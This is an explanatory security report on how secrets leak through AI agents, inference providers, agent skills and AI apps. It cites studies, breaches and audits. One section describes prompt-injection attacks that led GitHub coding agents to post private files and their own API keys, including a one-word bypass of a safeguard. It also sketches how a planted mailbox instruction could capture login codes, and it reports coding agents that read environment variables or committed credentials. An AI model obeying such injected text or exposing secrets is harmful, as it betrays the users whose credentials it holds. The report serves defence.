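Some of the differences reflect real growth, as Censys saw the number rise from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Others come from the search method. CyberDesserts warns that two methods can give results a thousandfold apart on the same day, because some find only servers that announce the software's name. The watchboard has a field for whether each installation is active, so its total may include many that have since gone offline.

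The evidence doesn't settle whether exposure fell. CyberDesserts interprets the drop from 135,000 to 63,070 as a sign that users had responded to the warnings, but the two numbers come from different companies' scanners. Censys's own count nearly tripled between January and March, though its queries differed, so those numbers aren't cleanly comparable either.

Being on the list also doesn't mean that a panel was open. Censys found that most of the panels it could reach still asked for a token, but gave no number for the rest. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes O'Reilly as saying that eight panels were open among those he had examined by hand. HackingPassion instead reports that eight of O'Reilly's 1,800 panels had no login, 47 had a working one, and the others were somewhere in between. Because the eight come only from the panels he examined by hand, they don't give a rate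 for all 1,800, let alone for the later, larger counts.

A panel with a login is still at risk if its software is out of date. BeyondMachines' *Massive Exposure of OpenClaw AI Agents Leaves 40,000 Instances Vulnerable* reports that about 15,200 of more than 40,000 reachable installations, over a third, had flaws that let an attacker run their own code. The number with these flaws is a far better guide to the danger than the total number reachable.

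About half of the 63,070 servers that CyberDesserts found were hosted by three Chinese cloud companies, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Many "local" agents evidently run on rented machines that are always on and have a public address. A laptop behind a home router would rarely appear in an internet scan, but its owner is more likely to open attachments and install games on it than on a rented server.

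### The infostealer theft of February 2026

On 13 February 2026 an infostealer copied the OpenClaw files from one user's computer. Hudson Rock reported that the malware had no special component for OpenClaw and copied files with certain extensions and folders with certain names. Alon Gal, the firm's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer that has been available ready-made to criminals since 2018.

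Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim's Digital Life* nevertheless says that criminals now appear to be hunting for these secrets. Hudson Rock gives OpenClaw's own folder as an example of the names the malware looked for, which could mean either that the malware's list included that name or that a general search for sensitive files picked up the folder. If the name was on the list, somebody had added it within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular. In either case, the thief would not have needed to find a flaw in OpenClaw.

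The thief got the panel's token, the device's private key and the agent's memory files. According to an analysis by Hudson Rock's AI system, the theft could lead to a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity. The firm did not report that anyone had used the files, and they are not all equally useful to an attacker.

- The panel token is useful to an outsider only if he can connect to the panel. OpenClaw's server merely checks this token, so it could store a hash, as Moltbook could have done. That would help less here, because the user's browser and command-line tools run on the same computer and need a readable copy.
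- The private key might let the thief pass as the victim's device. A private key is meant to protect against copied tokens, since a thief with the token alone cannot prove who he is. Here the key was an ordinary file in the same collection, so he got both.
- The memory files probably held notes on the victim's activities, messages and appointments. Rotation can't help with these, because the thief keeps what he has read.

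The victim of such a theft has to clean the computer first, or the malware will copy the replacement credentials too. Then she has to rotate each provider key, revoke each OAuth grant at the service that issued it, log out the linked chat apps and pair her devices again. Nobody else has a list of what she had connected, so she has to work that out herself.

### What a keychain protects against

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, rated OpenClaw's unencrypted storage a critical threat and recommended the operating system's keychain, a protected store that encrypts each entry with a key that depends on the user's login. A program requests an entry from the system by name, so it doesn't have to keep the entry in a file.

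Keeping secrets in the operating system's credential store would have protected them in the February theft, because malware that only copies files would have obtained encrypted data. But the system decrypts entries while the user is logged in, which is also when malware runs. On Windows, a program running as the user can generally read the user's saved secrets. A Mac can limit an entry to the program that saved it and ask the user before releasing it to another, so the protection then depends on the user's answer. OpenClaw runs on Node.js, a general-purpose program for running scripts, and permission granted to Node.js itself could extend to any script it runs.

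Chrome encrypts saved passwords with the help of the operating system, and infostealer developers responded by writing components that decrypt them. Hudson Rock expects these developers to write similar components for OpenClaw.

| Threat | Ordinary file with strict permissions | Keychain |
|---|---|---|
| Another account on the same computer | Protected | Protected |
| Lost backup, or stolen disk without encryption | Readable | Protected |
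| Malware that only copies files | Readable | Protected |
| Malware that requests secrets as the user | Readable | Often readable |
| Agent that follows a prompt injection | Readable | Readable if the agent's commands can request it |

A rented server gains less, because nobody is there to type a password after a restart, so the secret that unlocks the store has to be on the server too. External password managers have the same problem. OpenClaw supports Bitwarden, for example, but its server needs a Bitwarden access token before it can fetch anything. This is still an improvement because the owner can revoke that one token to block further access, but a thief who finds it before then can use it to fetch the stored credentials.

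### What OpenClaw has changed, and how far users follow

The project has responded quickly to most of these problems. In late February, a month after the first reports, it added commands for moving keys out of the settings file, as Samer described in *OpenClaw v2026.2.26 Ships Secrets Management*. A user can now keep a key in 1Password, Bitwarden or HashiCorp Vault and put only a reference to it in the file.

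The change is optional for each key. According to OpenClaw's documentation in May, storing keys in plain text still worked, and the references reduced the danger only after every supported key had moved and a built-in audit found no leftover copies. Leftovers include old backups and copied settings files, so moving an OpenAI key to 1Password does little to protect it if last month's backup still contains a copy.

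These references also exclude OAuth refresh tokens. OpenClaw doesn't explain this at length, but a likely reason is that some services issue a new refresh token at each renewal, and the program can't save it to the outside store because its connection there is read-only. The tokens for tools connected by OAuth therefore remain in a local database file. The documentation recommends protecting such secrets by other means, such as running OpenClaw under a separate account on the computer. An infostealer in the owner's everyday account would then normally be unable to read them.

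OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes another option, off by default, in which the commands the agent runs never receive the real key.

OpenClaw has made it much harder to leave out a login. On an ordinary computer, the panel accepts only local connections by default. Container images accept outside connections by default so that the container's network can reach them, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. OpenClaw refuses to start with a setting wider than local-only unless the user has configured a login. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that the August 2026 version also blocks network installations that would expose the panel without a login.

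The setup program in that release also searches the computer for existing logins to ChatGPT, Codex or Claude, and offers to use them. This saves beginners from copying keys by hand, which can leave stray copies in notes and chats. But it also makes one more program depend on logins being stored where any program running as the user can find them.

According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits then audited the code and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. In one recurring problem, a running task could keep permissions that the owner had since withdrawn. The project had fixed all the actionable flaws by the time it published the results in September. Five days later, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026) listed a new high-severity flaw, a missing permission check in the connector for the workplace chat service Slack. Such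 reports will continue while the software changes this fast, so users need to update often.

There is little evidence on whether users secure their own installations, and it is not encouraging. BeyondMachines reported 15,200 vulnerable installations, one result of leaving updates to users. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* recommends that individuals keep the panel local and reach it through an encrypted tunnel, yet at the end of March more than 63,000 servers were still reachable from the open internet. Scanners can't detect whether owners have moved their keys to an external store, because that change happens on the owner's disk. Probably only a minority have done so, since it takes several steps and the agent works just as well without it.

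## Secrets that pass through prompts, logs and skills

A keychain protects a secret until a program retrieves it. Most programs then use the secret for one purpose and don't need to record it. A mail program, for example, sends the password only to the mail server. AI agents are different because a language model works only on the text it receives. If a key has to be given to the model, it becomes part of a conversation, and conversations are copied into histories, logs and notes.

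### One key and its copies

Suppose Dana's bookkeeping service has no "connect" button, only an API key. She pastes the key into the chat and asks her assistant to use it to upload her invoices. Products differ in what they keep, but each copy of the key in this table results from an ordinary design choice.

| Copy | Why it exists | Who might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history in the vendor's database | Dana can scroll back | The vendor's staff, anyone who gets into the database |
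| Requests to the model company | The model needs the conversation so far | The model company and every company that passes the request on |
| Logs | Engineers look for faults and abuse | Anyone who can open the logs |
| The agent's memory | The agent saves a note for next month's invoices | The model in later conversations, including any that contain a stranger's text |
| Scripts and commands | The agent puts the key where it will use it | Other programs on the same machine |
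| Stored samples | A company tests or trains its systems on real requests | Its staff and contractors, anyone who gets into the sample store |

A model generally keeps nothing between requests, so the agent program usually resends the whole conversation each time. If Dana pastes the key into the first of ten messages, and the assistant calls the model three times per message, the vendor's server sends the key to the model company 30 times.

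Earlier incidents exposed several of these copies. Chat & Ask AI's open database held conversation histories, LiteLLM's March bug put keys into logs, and the February 2026 infostealer took OpenClaw's memory files.

Deleting the chat removes it from Dana's history, and perhaps from other places if the vendor's deletion feature covers them. It won't remove the copy in a log at a company she has never dealt with. Revoking the key at the bookkeeping service disables every copy of the key at once, but she has no way to disable copies of the invoices from the same conversation.

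A key can also enter the conversation without anyone pasting it. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and leaked live passwords. It also repeatedly read entire configuration files, over ten sessions. This is a single anecdote, but the behaviour is easy to explain, because reading the whole file is the simplest way to find one setting. Everything the agent reads goes to the model.

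The user may never have heard of the companies that handle the requests. In November 2026, Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, disclosed its second security incident. According to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, the incident exposed some chats from Notion AI, the assistant in a popular note-taking product. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reports that leaked OpenAI documents show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve its models, and that those prompts can include sensitive personal information. A key in such a prompt would have an unintended reader even without a breach.

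### Two million planted secrets

Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, tested where such copies end up. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a web link and a set of fake keys for Amazon's cloud, AWS, which opened only an empty account. Security staff call this kind of bait a canary token. Because the researchers put no link or set of keys in more than one prompt, any attempt to use one showed which prompt somebody had read and which service they had sent it to.

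In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reports breaches at three companies that run models, theft of prompts, and services that ignored privacy settings. Dragos has not named the companies. None of them knew of its breach until the researchers contacted it, although the earliest breach had begun in mid-July.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach. The researchers sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods in late October, each key in exactly one request. The thief got every request sent in those periods and tried some of the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so the thief was evidently copying traffic as it arrived rather than reading stored conversations.

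Many providers offer Zero Data Retention, under which they do not routinely store a prompt or its answer after processing the request. An intruder on the provider's server can still copy a prompt while the provider is processing it. In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had Zero Data Retention enabled.

The method is unusually convincing for research by a security company, because nobody could have found the planted keys anywhere else. It gives only a minimum estimate of theft, though, because a thief who read prompts for business secrets and ignored the keys and links would not have triggered an alarm. The planted prompts also travelled alongside real customers' requests, which Dragos says the thieves almost certainly copied too.

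OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to many of these providers, responded to the findings on 22 November by removing three providers and withdrawing the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's connection to one model. OpenRouter said the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

#### Sellers who read the prompts

According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), Dragos examined an unnamed marketplace that sends each request to the reseller with the lowest price. Sellers there can turn on logging and keep customers' prompts, so they can steal credentials without breaking in. The sellers the researchers traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts, typed login attempts by hand, and tested several of the AWS keys from the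 same computer.

The researchers had sent one of those keys through a different service, which forwarded some of its traffic to the marketplace, The Hacker News reports. That service says it has stopped. Choosing a reputable intermediary was therefore not enough, because customers could not see that it was forwarding their traffic. Dragos traced about 2,000 such routes and found several hundred unidentified systems along them. One seller was adding hidden text to every prompt, so a company in the middle can change what the model reads as well as copy it.

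Dragos advises developers to choose which companies run their models, to check that privacy settings really change where requests go, and to avoid reseller marketplaces. Dana can't do any of this because her vendor makes these choices. A vendor can also plant fake keys in its own requests, as the researchers did, and treat any use of them as a break-in. Running an open model on one's own hardware avoids the intermediaries, but the cheapest complete machine Dragos lists costs $6,950. For most teams, Dragos thinks this is worthwhile only for the most sensitive work.

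#### Links that MiniMax opened

A private web link can be a secret too. If a document opens for anyone who has its address, the address works like a bearer token.

Dragos found that one Chinese AI lab's systems opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention, the share was about two-thirds. The same happened with prompts sent to American companies that resell the lab's models, so these companies were passing requests back to the lab. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), relaying Reuters, says Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that exposed users' confidential data.

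MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs, and automatically opened some of them. It said it had recorded only links and internet addresses and, apart from the opened links, had found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. It has switched off the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from its logs.

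Automatic checking of links is a common security measure, and it would explain most of the visits. It explains two of Dragos' other observations less well. A program on another company's cloud later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only in prompts sent to this lab's models. And 24 days after one prompt was sent, somebody posted its link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, where people opened it from six devices within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, and concluded that whoever posted it had a copy of the whole prompt, but a log of complete links would have been enough. If that prompt went to MiniMax, the posting is consistent with the company's explanation, though it would also mean that staff were passing customers' links around.

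Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers of three of them to treat any secret they had sent as exposed. The advice is sensible whichever explanation is right, because customers can't inspect MiniMax's logs and replacing a key takes only minutes.

### Together AI's stored samples

In Dragos' largest case, the thief copied prompts in transit. Together AI, which also runs models for other companies, leaked prompts that it had chosen to keep. According to its *Security event* (2026), the leak affected a subset of the prompts submitted to its service in June and July 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) gives the sequence of events.

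1. Together AI kept samples of customers' requests to three models, mainly from 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July. It said that it had authorisation to collect them for software testing.
2. It stored them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data.
3. An AI coding agent, working on a separate project whose code is public on GitHub, included a credential in that code. The credential opened the private repository.
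4. An outsider used the credential to download the samples before the company undid the change.
5. Together AI disclosed the incident on 21 November. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

The outsider then tested secrets found in the samples, according to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*. A customer who had pasted a working key into a prompt in July could therefore lose it through a mistake in an unrelated project. The announcement came at least four months after the last of the main collection dates, and until then such a customer had no public warning to replace the key.

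Dragos did not name the three providers in its study, but Together AI may be one of them. The planted decoys suggest this, as do the dates. The earliest breach in the study began in mid-July, and Together AI made its announcement two days after Moore's report.

The coding agent's mistake made the news, but Together AI's earlier decision to store real customers' text for testing mattered more. A person at LiteLLM had made the same mistake as the agent in May, with the company's master key. Together AI could have limited the damage when it decided to store the text. A program that removed recognisable keys before storage would have caught many of them, because keys from Amazon, OpenAI and others begin with known characters. It would have missed most passwords, which look like any other word. Storing the text for less time would have protected both keys and passwords.

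### The study of 17,022 skills

Dana pasted her key into the conversation, but a skill can put one there without her knowledge. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on SkillsMP, a large public marketplace that listed 170,226 skills on 12 February 2026. They took a random tenth of these skills and narrowed the sample in stages.

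| Stage | What the researchers did | Skills remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Drew 10 per cent of the marketplace at random | 17,022 |
| Keyword search | Looked in instructions and code for words and prefixes typical of credentials | 8,679 |
| Closer reading by program | Kept instructions that spoke of sending or storing a credential, or that resembled prompt injection or trickery, and code that passed a credential to a function that prints, saves or transmits | 3,156 |
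| Sandbox | Ran each skill with fake credentials and watched for leaks | 1,427 |
| Manual review | Three researchers compared what each skill did with what it said it did | 520 |

The researchers ran each skill with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in the sandbox, an isolated machine. They placed fake keys where a user would keep real ones, and marked each key so that they could trace it to one skill. They ran every skill three times on an ordinary task, then three more times with an attacker's instruction hidden in outside content that the skill read, such as a web page. They recorded network traffic, saved files and printed text. A skill went on to manual review if it leaked in at least two of the ordinary runs or in any of the attacked ones.

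The 520 skills that leaked credentials made up 3.1 per cent of the sample and contained 1,708 separate issues. If the sample is representative, about 5,200 skills across the whole marketplace leak credentials. The three reviewers worked separately and agreed closely. They attributed the leaks to carelessness in 437 of the 520 skills and judged the other 83 malicious.

#### Why printed text becomes exposure

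Chen and colleagues found 1,371 issues in the careless skills, and 1,007 of these, or 73.5 per cent, were programs printing credentials or returning them in their output. (Including the issues in malicious skills, the share is 59 per cent.) Developers print values to check that a program works. A developer testing a login might write the first of these lines and forget to change it to the second before publishing:

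```python
print("login ok", tokens)
print("login ok")
```

Printing a token is almost harmless when a developer runs the program themselves, because only they see the output. When an agent runs the same program, the agent software adds all of the output to the conversation so that the model can see what happened. The token is then in the history, in every later request to the model company, and possibly in logs and memory. One skill for Google's office services printed both the access token and the refresh token in this way. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent can then try to get it to repeat the tokens.

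The developer's mistake is an old one, but the agent's design makes it worse, so a fix in the agent software would do more than thousands of fixes to individual skills. Chen and colleagues recommend that the software remove recognisable credentials from printed output before the model receives it. Like a filter for stored samples, this one would miss ordinary passwords. It would still be a low-effort improvement, because most of the keys and tokens in the study have a recognisable form.

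#### Keys written into the skill

In 107 skills, developers had left credentials in the code, documentation or settings. These secrets usually belong to the developer, not to the people who install the skill. Some skills for collecting data from websites came with a logged-in session, so every user's requests would go out under the developer's account.

About 72 per cent of these cases showed signs of AI help in the project's change history. The researchers take this to suggest that coding assistants spread insecure habits, but the evidence doesn't establish that, because the study doesn't report how common AI help was among skills without such keys. If developers wrote 72 per cent of all skills with AI help, the figure would show no link between AI help and such keys. Radware's *The New .env* offers contrary evidence from a related kind of file, the written instructions that developers give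 to coding agents. Radware, which sells security products, found a real credential in about 0.7 per cent of the files of one common type, and says that a person had typed it in more than eight times out of ten.

Developers fixed 91.6 per cent of the cases after Chen and colleagues reported them. But people often publish their own copies of a repository, called forks, and fixing the original does not change them. The researchers found the removed credentials in more than 50 forks. As with LiteLLM's master key, only revoking the secret makes the copies harmless. Agents now search public code too. Kenst (2026), in *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own*, reports that an OpenAI model found an exposed token for the email service Mailinator in a public repository and used it, and that OpenAI then notified those concerned.

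#### The malicious skills

The 83 malicious skills are about one in every 200 of the sample. One accurately described itself in its written instructions as a weather forecast tool, but its code also read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. Another hid code in its logo file. When an agent displayed the image, the code collected the user's login sessions from the browser window. To find both attacks, a reviewer would have had to check the code and image files as well as the descriptions.

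SkillsMP removed all 83 after the report, but removing skills by name works poorly. After someone reported one malicious trading skill, the maintainers of another skill collection banned its publisher and found four remaining copies by searching for its name, but the code kept spreading. The researchers traced a single hostile program to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. Searching for the hostile code would have found far more copies.

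#### What "exploitable" and "leak" mean in the study

Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills, or 89.6 per cent, were exploitable during normal use. The other 54 had a credential in their files but did not leak one when they ran. "Normal use" includes cases where a user does nothing unusual but the agent reads a hostile web page. Only 283 of the 520 skills leaked in at least two of the three ordinary runs. The other 237 behaved normally on ordinary tasks and leaked only in the runs with a hidden instruction. At least 183 of the 466 must come from these 237, so 89.6 per cent is not the share of skills that leak without an attacker.

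The sandbox used fake credentials, so the percentage measures how many skills provide a way to leak a key, not actual thefts. The study also doesn't report how many people had installed each skill, so it can't be used to estimate how many users were at risk.

The definition of a leak is also narrow. Chen and colleagues count an exposure only if the skill neither declared it nor needed it for its stated function. They classed 907 of the 1,427 suspicious skills as benign because the skills disclosed that they would send the credential and had a reason to. Suppose a skill discloses that it will send Dana's mailbox token to its developer's server, and it needs the token there. The study would count this skill as safe, even if the developer stored the token as badly as the vendors in earlier incidents did. The 3.1 per cent covers careless and hostile skills, but users can lose credentials through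 honest ones too.

In other respects the study probably undercounts. Its code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, followed a credential only within a single function, and did not track a key that the program had first copied into another variable. Each sandbox run stopped after two minutes, so a skill that waited longer before stealing anything would have gone undetected in the sandbox. Rates in other marketplaces may be higher or lower.

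### When a stranger's text asks for the secret

In the cases so far, a secret leaks because somebody gets a copy of the text containing it. With prompt injection, the agent itself hands over the secret, as researchers have demonstrated on agents that help developers on GitHub.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, describes the first case under the name GitLost. Researchers posted what looked like an ordinary problem report in an organisation's public repository, but it also asked the agent to fetch information from the organisation's other repositories. After trying several versions, they found that adding a single word got the request past GitHub's safeguards. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment.

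In the other case, the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University hid an instruction in the title of a proposed code change, according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. Anthropic's tool for reviewing code on GitHub responded by posting its own API key as a comment. The same instruction worked on Google's and GitHub's agents. One of the three vendors had predicted the problem in its system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks.

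Neither agent exceeded its permissions. GitHub allowed the first agent to read the private repository and write public comments, and the second needed its key to call the model. The attack worked because each agent could read something private, received text from a stranger, and could write where that stranger could see. Removing any one of these would have stopped the disclosure. The agent that answered public notes could have been limited to the repository where the note appeared. The reviewing agent could have called the model through a credential broker, so that it had no key to post.

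Both cases are demonstrations by researchers who wanted the faults repaired. The thefts at Together AI and at the providers in Dragos' study were real, but none of the accounts attributes them to prompt injection. The thieves copied prompts in bulk, which is probably the better way to steal many keys, because an intruder at a provider can read every customer's text, while an injected instruction usually reaches one agent at a time. Thieves may also be using injection without their victims noticing, because an agent that follows a planted instruction leaves a log entry that looks like normal work.

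In sandbox tests by Chen and colleagues, 256 of the skills that reviewers judged careless rather than malicious leaked a credential in at least one of the three runs with a planted instruction. The instruction could be as blunt as a line on a web page telling the agent to output the key. A real attacker can try many more times and with better wording, so the true number is probably higher for the model they tested. Later models may resist more of these attempts.

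Dana's assistant meets all the conditions of the GitHub cases. It can read her private mail, anyone who knows her address can send it text, and it may be able to send mail on her behalf. Her mailbox also contains secrets she has never thought of as being there, such as the one-time codes that services send when she logs in. These codes are normally a poor target because they expire within minutes, but an agent that checks for new mail automatically can pass one on in seconds. A thief could plant an instruction in her mailbox, start a login in her name, and receive the code while it still works, without holding a token for her account.

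## What the record shows about security practice in startups

Dragos learned of the thefts at three model-hosting companies because it had planted keys there, and none of the three had noticed an intruder. Many of the other incidents also became public because an outsider, often working for a firm that sells security products, looked for faults and published what they found. The incidents therefore show what can go wrong at a young AI company, but not how often it does.

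Some faults are also more likely to be published than others. Researchers find open databases easily because anyone can copy a public key from a web page and test whether it opens the database, but nobody outside a company can see refresh tokens in its logs. New AI products are more newsworthy than old accounting software, and larger firms often run bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report faults privately.

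A list of incidents also omits the total number of companies, so it can't show which group has incidents more often. Suppose a year's reports name nine AI startups and one older company. If there are 9,000 such startups and 100 such older companies, the reports name 0.1 per cent of the startups and 1 per cent of the older companies, a rate ten times as high. Several audits help because they started from a set of apps and counted the faulty ones.

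### What the app audits counted

CovertLabs, which makes tools for investigators, publishes Firehound, a register of iPhone apps that expose user data. According to 9to5Mac's *Firehound is a huge repository of App Store apps exposing data*, the register listed 198 apps and marked 196 as exposing data, mostly through badly secured databases or cloud storage. heise's *Millionfold data leaks at AI apps* notes that the criteria for choosing apps are unclear, and that developers who fix a fault can ask CovertLabs to remove their app. The proportion of listed apps marked as exposing data is therefore not a failure rate for AI apps in general.

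Harry, the researcher who reported Chat & Ask AI and who appears to be behind Firehound, has a better figure. He scanned 200 iPhone apps for the Firebase fault and found it in 103, according to Malwarebytes, though that share still depends on how he chose the 200. Both counts describe live exposures, in which outsiders could read real data, but the size of each exposure is harder to establish. Firehound put Chat & Ask AI at 406 million records from over 18 million users, while Harry told 404 Media about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. A record may not be the same as a message, but that doesn't explain the different numbers of users.

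The news site Cybernews identified 38,630 apps that advertise AI features among 1.8 million Android apps. TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* reports that 72 per cent of these contained at least one "hardcoded secret", meaning one written directly into the code. Cybernews used "secret" loosely. More than 81 per cent of the findings related to Google Cloud, and these included project identifiers and database addresses, which don't open anything by themselves. About two-thirds of the Google addresses led to systems that no longer existed. *Hundreds of Thousands of Mobile Apps May Now Be Exposing AI Access*, by the mobile security company Quokka, reports that 39.5 per cent of 250,000 apps contained ordinary Google keys.

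The exposures Cybernews confirmed were much rarer. It found 285 Firebase databases with no access control, fewer than one per 100 apps, and several hundred open storage areas that may have exposed more than 200 million files. In 42 per cent of the open databases, it found tables labelled as a proof of concept, which suggests an intruder had already been there. It rarely found keys for OpenAI, Gemini or Claude.

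Oversecured audited 17 companion and "AI girlfriend" apps on Google Play, which together have more than 150 million users. *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (Williams, 2026) reports that the company found 14 critical and 311 high-severity faults, and that attackers could find a route to stored conversations in 10 of the apps. Oversecured sells the kind of scanning it used, and nobody else can check the result because it left the apps unnamed, as their developers had not fixed them. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) explains what an exposed OpenAI token would allow but does not report testing one. It also concludes that every fault lay with the wrapper product and not the model company, which was inevitable because Oversecured audited only wrapper products.

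#### An audit that tested what it found

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mind your key*, tested whether the requests that AI apps send to their models could be reused. They collected 5,619 AI-related iPhone apps from the US App Store and drew a stratified random sample of 1,092, which six students tried to install by hand. They excluded 648 apps that failed to install or start, required payment or a special registration, or had no visible AI feature. For each of the remaining 444, the researchers recorded the app's request to the model and sent it again with a different question. The server answered for 282 apps, or 64 per cent.

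An answer did not always mean that the developer had made a mistake. In 136 of these apps, the request carried a token that the product had issued to its user, as Dana's app does in the sound design. The researchers were replaying a token from their own phone, which is a weakness mainly if the token lasts too long. After 90 days, 30 of the 136 tokens still worked, including one with a lifetime of 100 years. The other 146 apps had a serious fault because 54 sent the provider key itself and 92 relied on a server that answered anyone. Together with the 30 apps whose tokens still worked, that makes 176 apps with a clear fault, or about 40 per cent of the 444.

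The abstract's claim that 72 per cent of the apps "remained exploitable" after the researchers warned the developers also needs correcting, because the figure counts every app without a confirmed repair as still exploitable.

| What happened when the researchers tried again after 90 days | Apps |
|---|---|
| The server still answered | 66 |
| The server refused the request | 78 |
| The server could not be reached | 83 |
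| The server returned another error or a usage limit | 55 |

Twenty-three per cent were still exploitable. The 28 per cent figure overstates repairs, because 51 of the 78 refusals came from products whose tokens had expired. Among the 146 apps with a serious fault, 27 developers had cancelled the key or added a login.

### Secrets in public code

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (changes to code) in 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024. Secrets for AI services rose by 81 per cent to 1,275,105. Some of that rise comes from better detection, because the company added 105 detectors during the year, many for AI services. The number of commits grew by 43 per cent, so there were about 6 per cent fewer secrets per commit than in 2024.

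These totals count strings that look like secrets, and most of them don't work when someone tests them. The table compares two of GitGuardian's smaller samples with a study of mobile apps described in netidee's *Distinguished Paper Award at CCS* (2025). The second row covers the settings files that connect AI agents to outside tools. The third covers Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through infected code packages.

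| Where the strings came from | Candidates | Worked when tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,331 Android and iPhone apps | 10,164 | 416 | 4% |
| Agent settings files on public GitHub, 2025 | 24,008 | 2,117 | 9% |
| 6,943 machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2 | 33,185 | At least 3,760 | 11% |

The shares are minimums because an outsider can't test some credentials, such as a password to a private database, and some keys probably worked when their owners first leaked them.

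Valid secrets tend to stay valid for years. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked.

### How long the companies took

The published dates allow a rough comparison of seven cases. The start and end points of the interval vary by row, depending on what the company or the researchers disclosed, so the last column is not a ranking.

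| Company | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | Rabbitude obtains the keys, 16 May 2024 | Rabbitude publishes, and the keys still work, 25 June | 40 days |
| xAI | GitGuardian alerts the employee who leaked a key, 2 March 2025 | The key still works, 30 April | 59 days |
| Codeway (Chat & Ask AI) | Harry reports the open database, 20 January 2026 | Codeway fixes it | Hours |
| Moltbook | Wiz reports the open table, 31 January 2026 | Last of four fixes, 1 February | About 3 hours |
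| Context.ai | Intrusion, March 2026 | Public notice that the intruder probably took users' tokens, 19 April | At least 19 days |
| LiteLLM | Master key appears in a public file, 27 May 2026 | An attacker uses it, 10 October | 136 days |
| OpenCode | Intrusion, night of 16 October 2026 | Announcement and emails to users | The next day |

Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users* gives the date of Harry's report to Codeway. Rabbit disputes its row in the table and says it was not notified until 25 June.

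The two quickest repairs both followed a clear outside report about a database rule, which one person can change without breaking much else. The longest delays involved leaked keys, which cause no fault that anyone would notice. GitGuardian explains that teams copy credentials into build systems, program images and one another's repositories, and often don't replace a leaked one because doing so would break something.

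Developers often delete the visible copy of a secret but leave the secret working. LiteLLM did this with its master key. In the mobile app study, some developers removed credentials from later versions of an app without cancelling them, so anyone with an old version could still use them. Of the 77 developers who replied to the researchers' warnings, one wrote that a fix would be too expensive.

Disused systems cause similar trouble. OpenCode was decommissioning the system that leaked its users' keys, Comet's intruder came in through an inactive account, and Context.ai had closed its product without noticing that the thief still had working tokens. The 83 apps whose servers had gone offline in Gao and colleagues' retest may be further examples, since some may have contained a provider key, and shutting down a server does not cancel the key.

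Security notices often reach the wrong person or arrive after the damage is done. GitGuardian's automatic warnings go to whoever made the commit, who may not tell their employer. Context.ai's users learned of the theft weeks later. Some OpenCode users saw charges before they saw the company's email, even though it came the day after the intrusion.

### AI-written code

Moltbook's founder said an AI had written all of his site. An AI had also written most of the METR researcher's app whose login silently failed, and Together AI's leaked credential got into public code through a coding agent. AI-written code may explain much of the record.

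The most direct evidence comes from GitGuardian, which found that 3.2 per cent of the public commits listing Anthropic's Claude Code as a co-author in 2025 contained a secret, against 1.5 per cent of all public commits. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) applies the comparison to assistants in general, though the figures cover only Claude Code.

The monthly figures are weaker evidence. Claude Code's rate peaked in August 2025 at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, the same as the human rate. (The 3.2 per cent average for the whole year is higher than the rate in the worst month, so GitGuardian must have calculated the two differently.) Commit size accounts for much of the gap. From April, commits made with Claude Code were about twice as long as others, and a longer change has more places where a key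 can appear. By the end of the year, the differences in length and leak rate had both disappeared.

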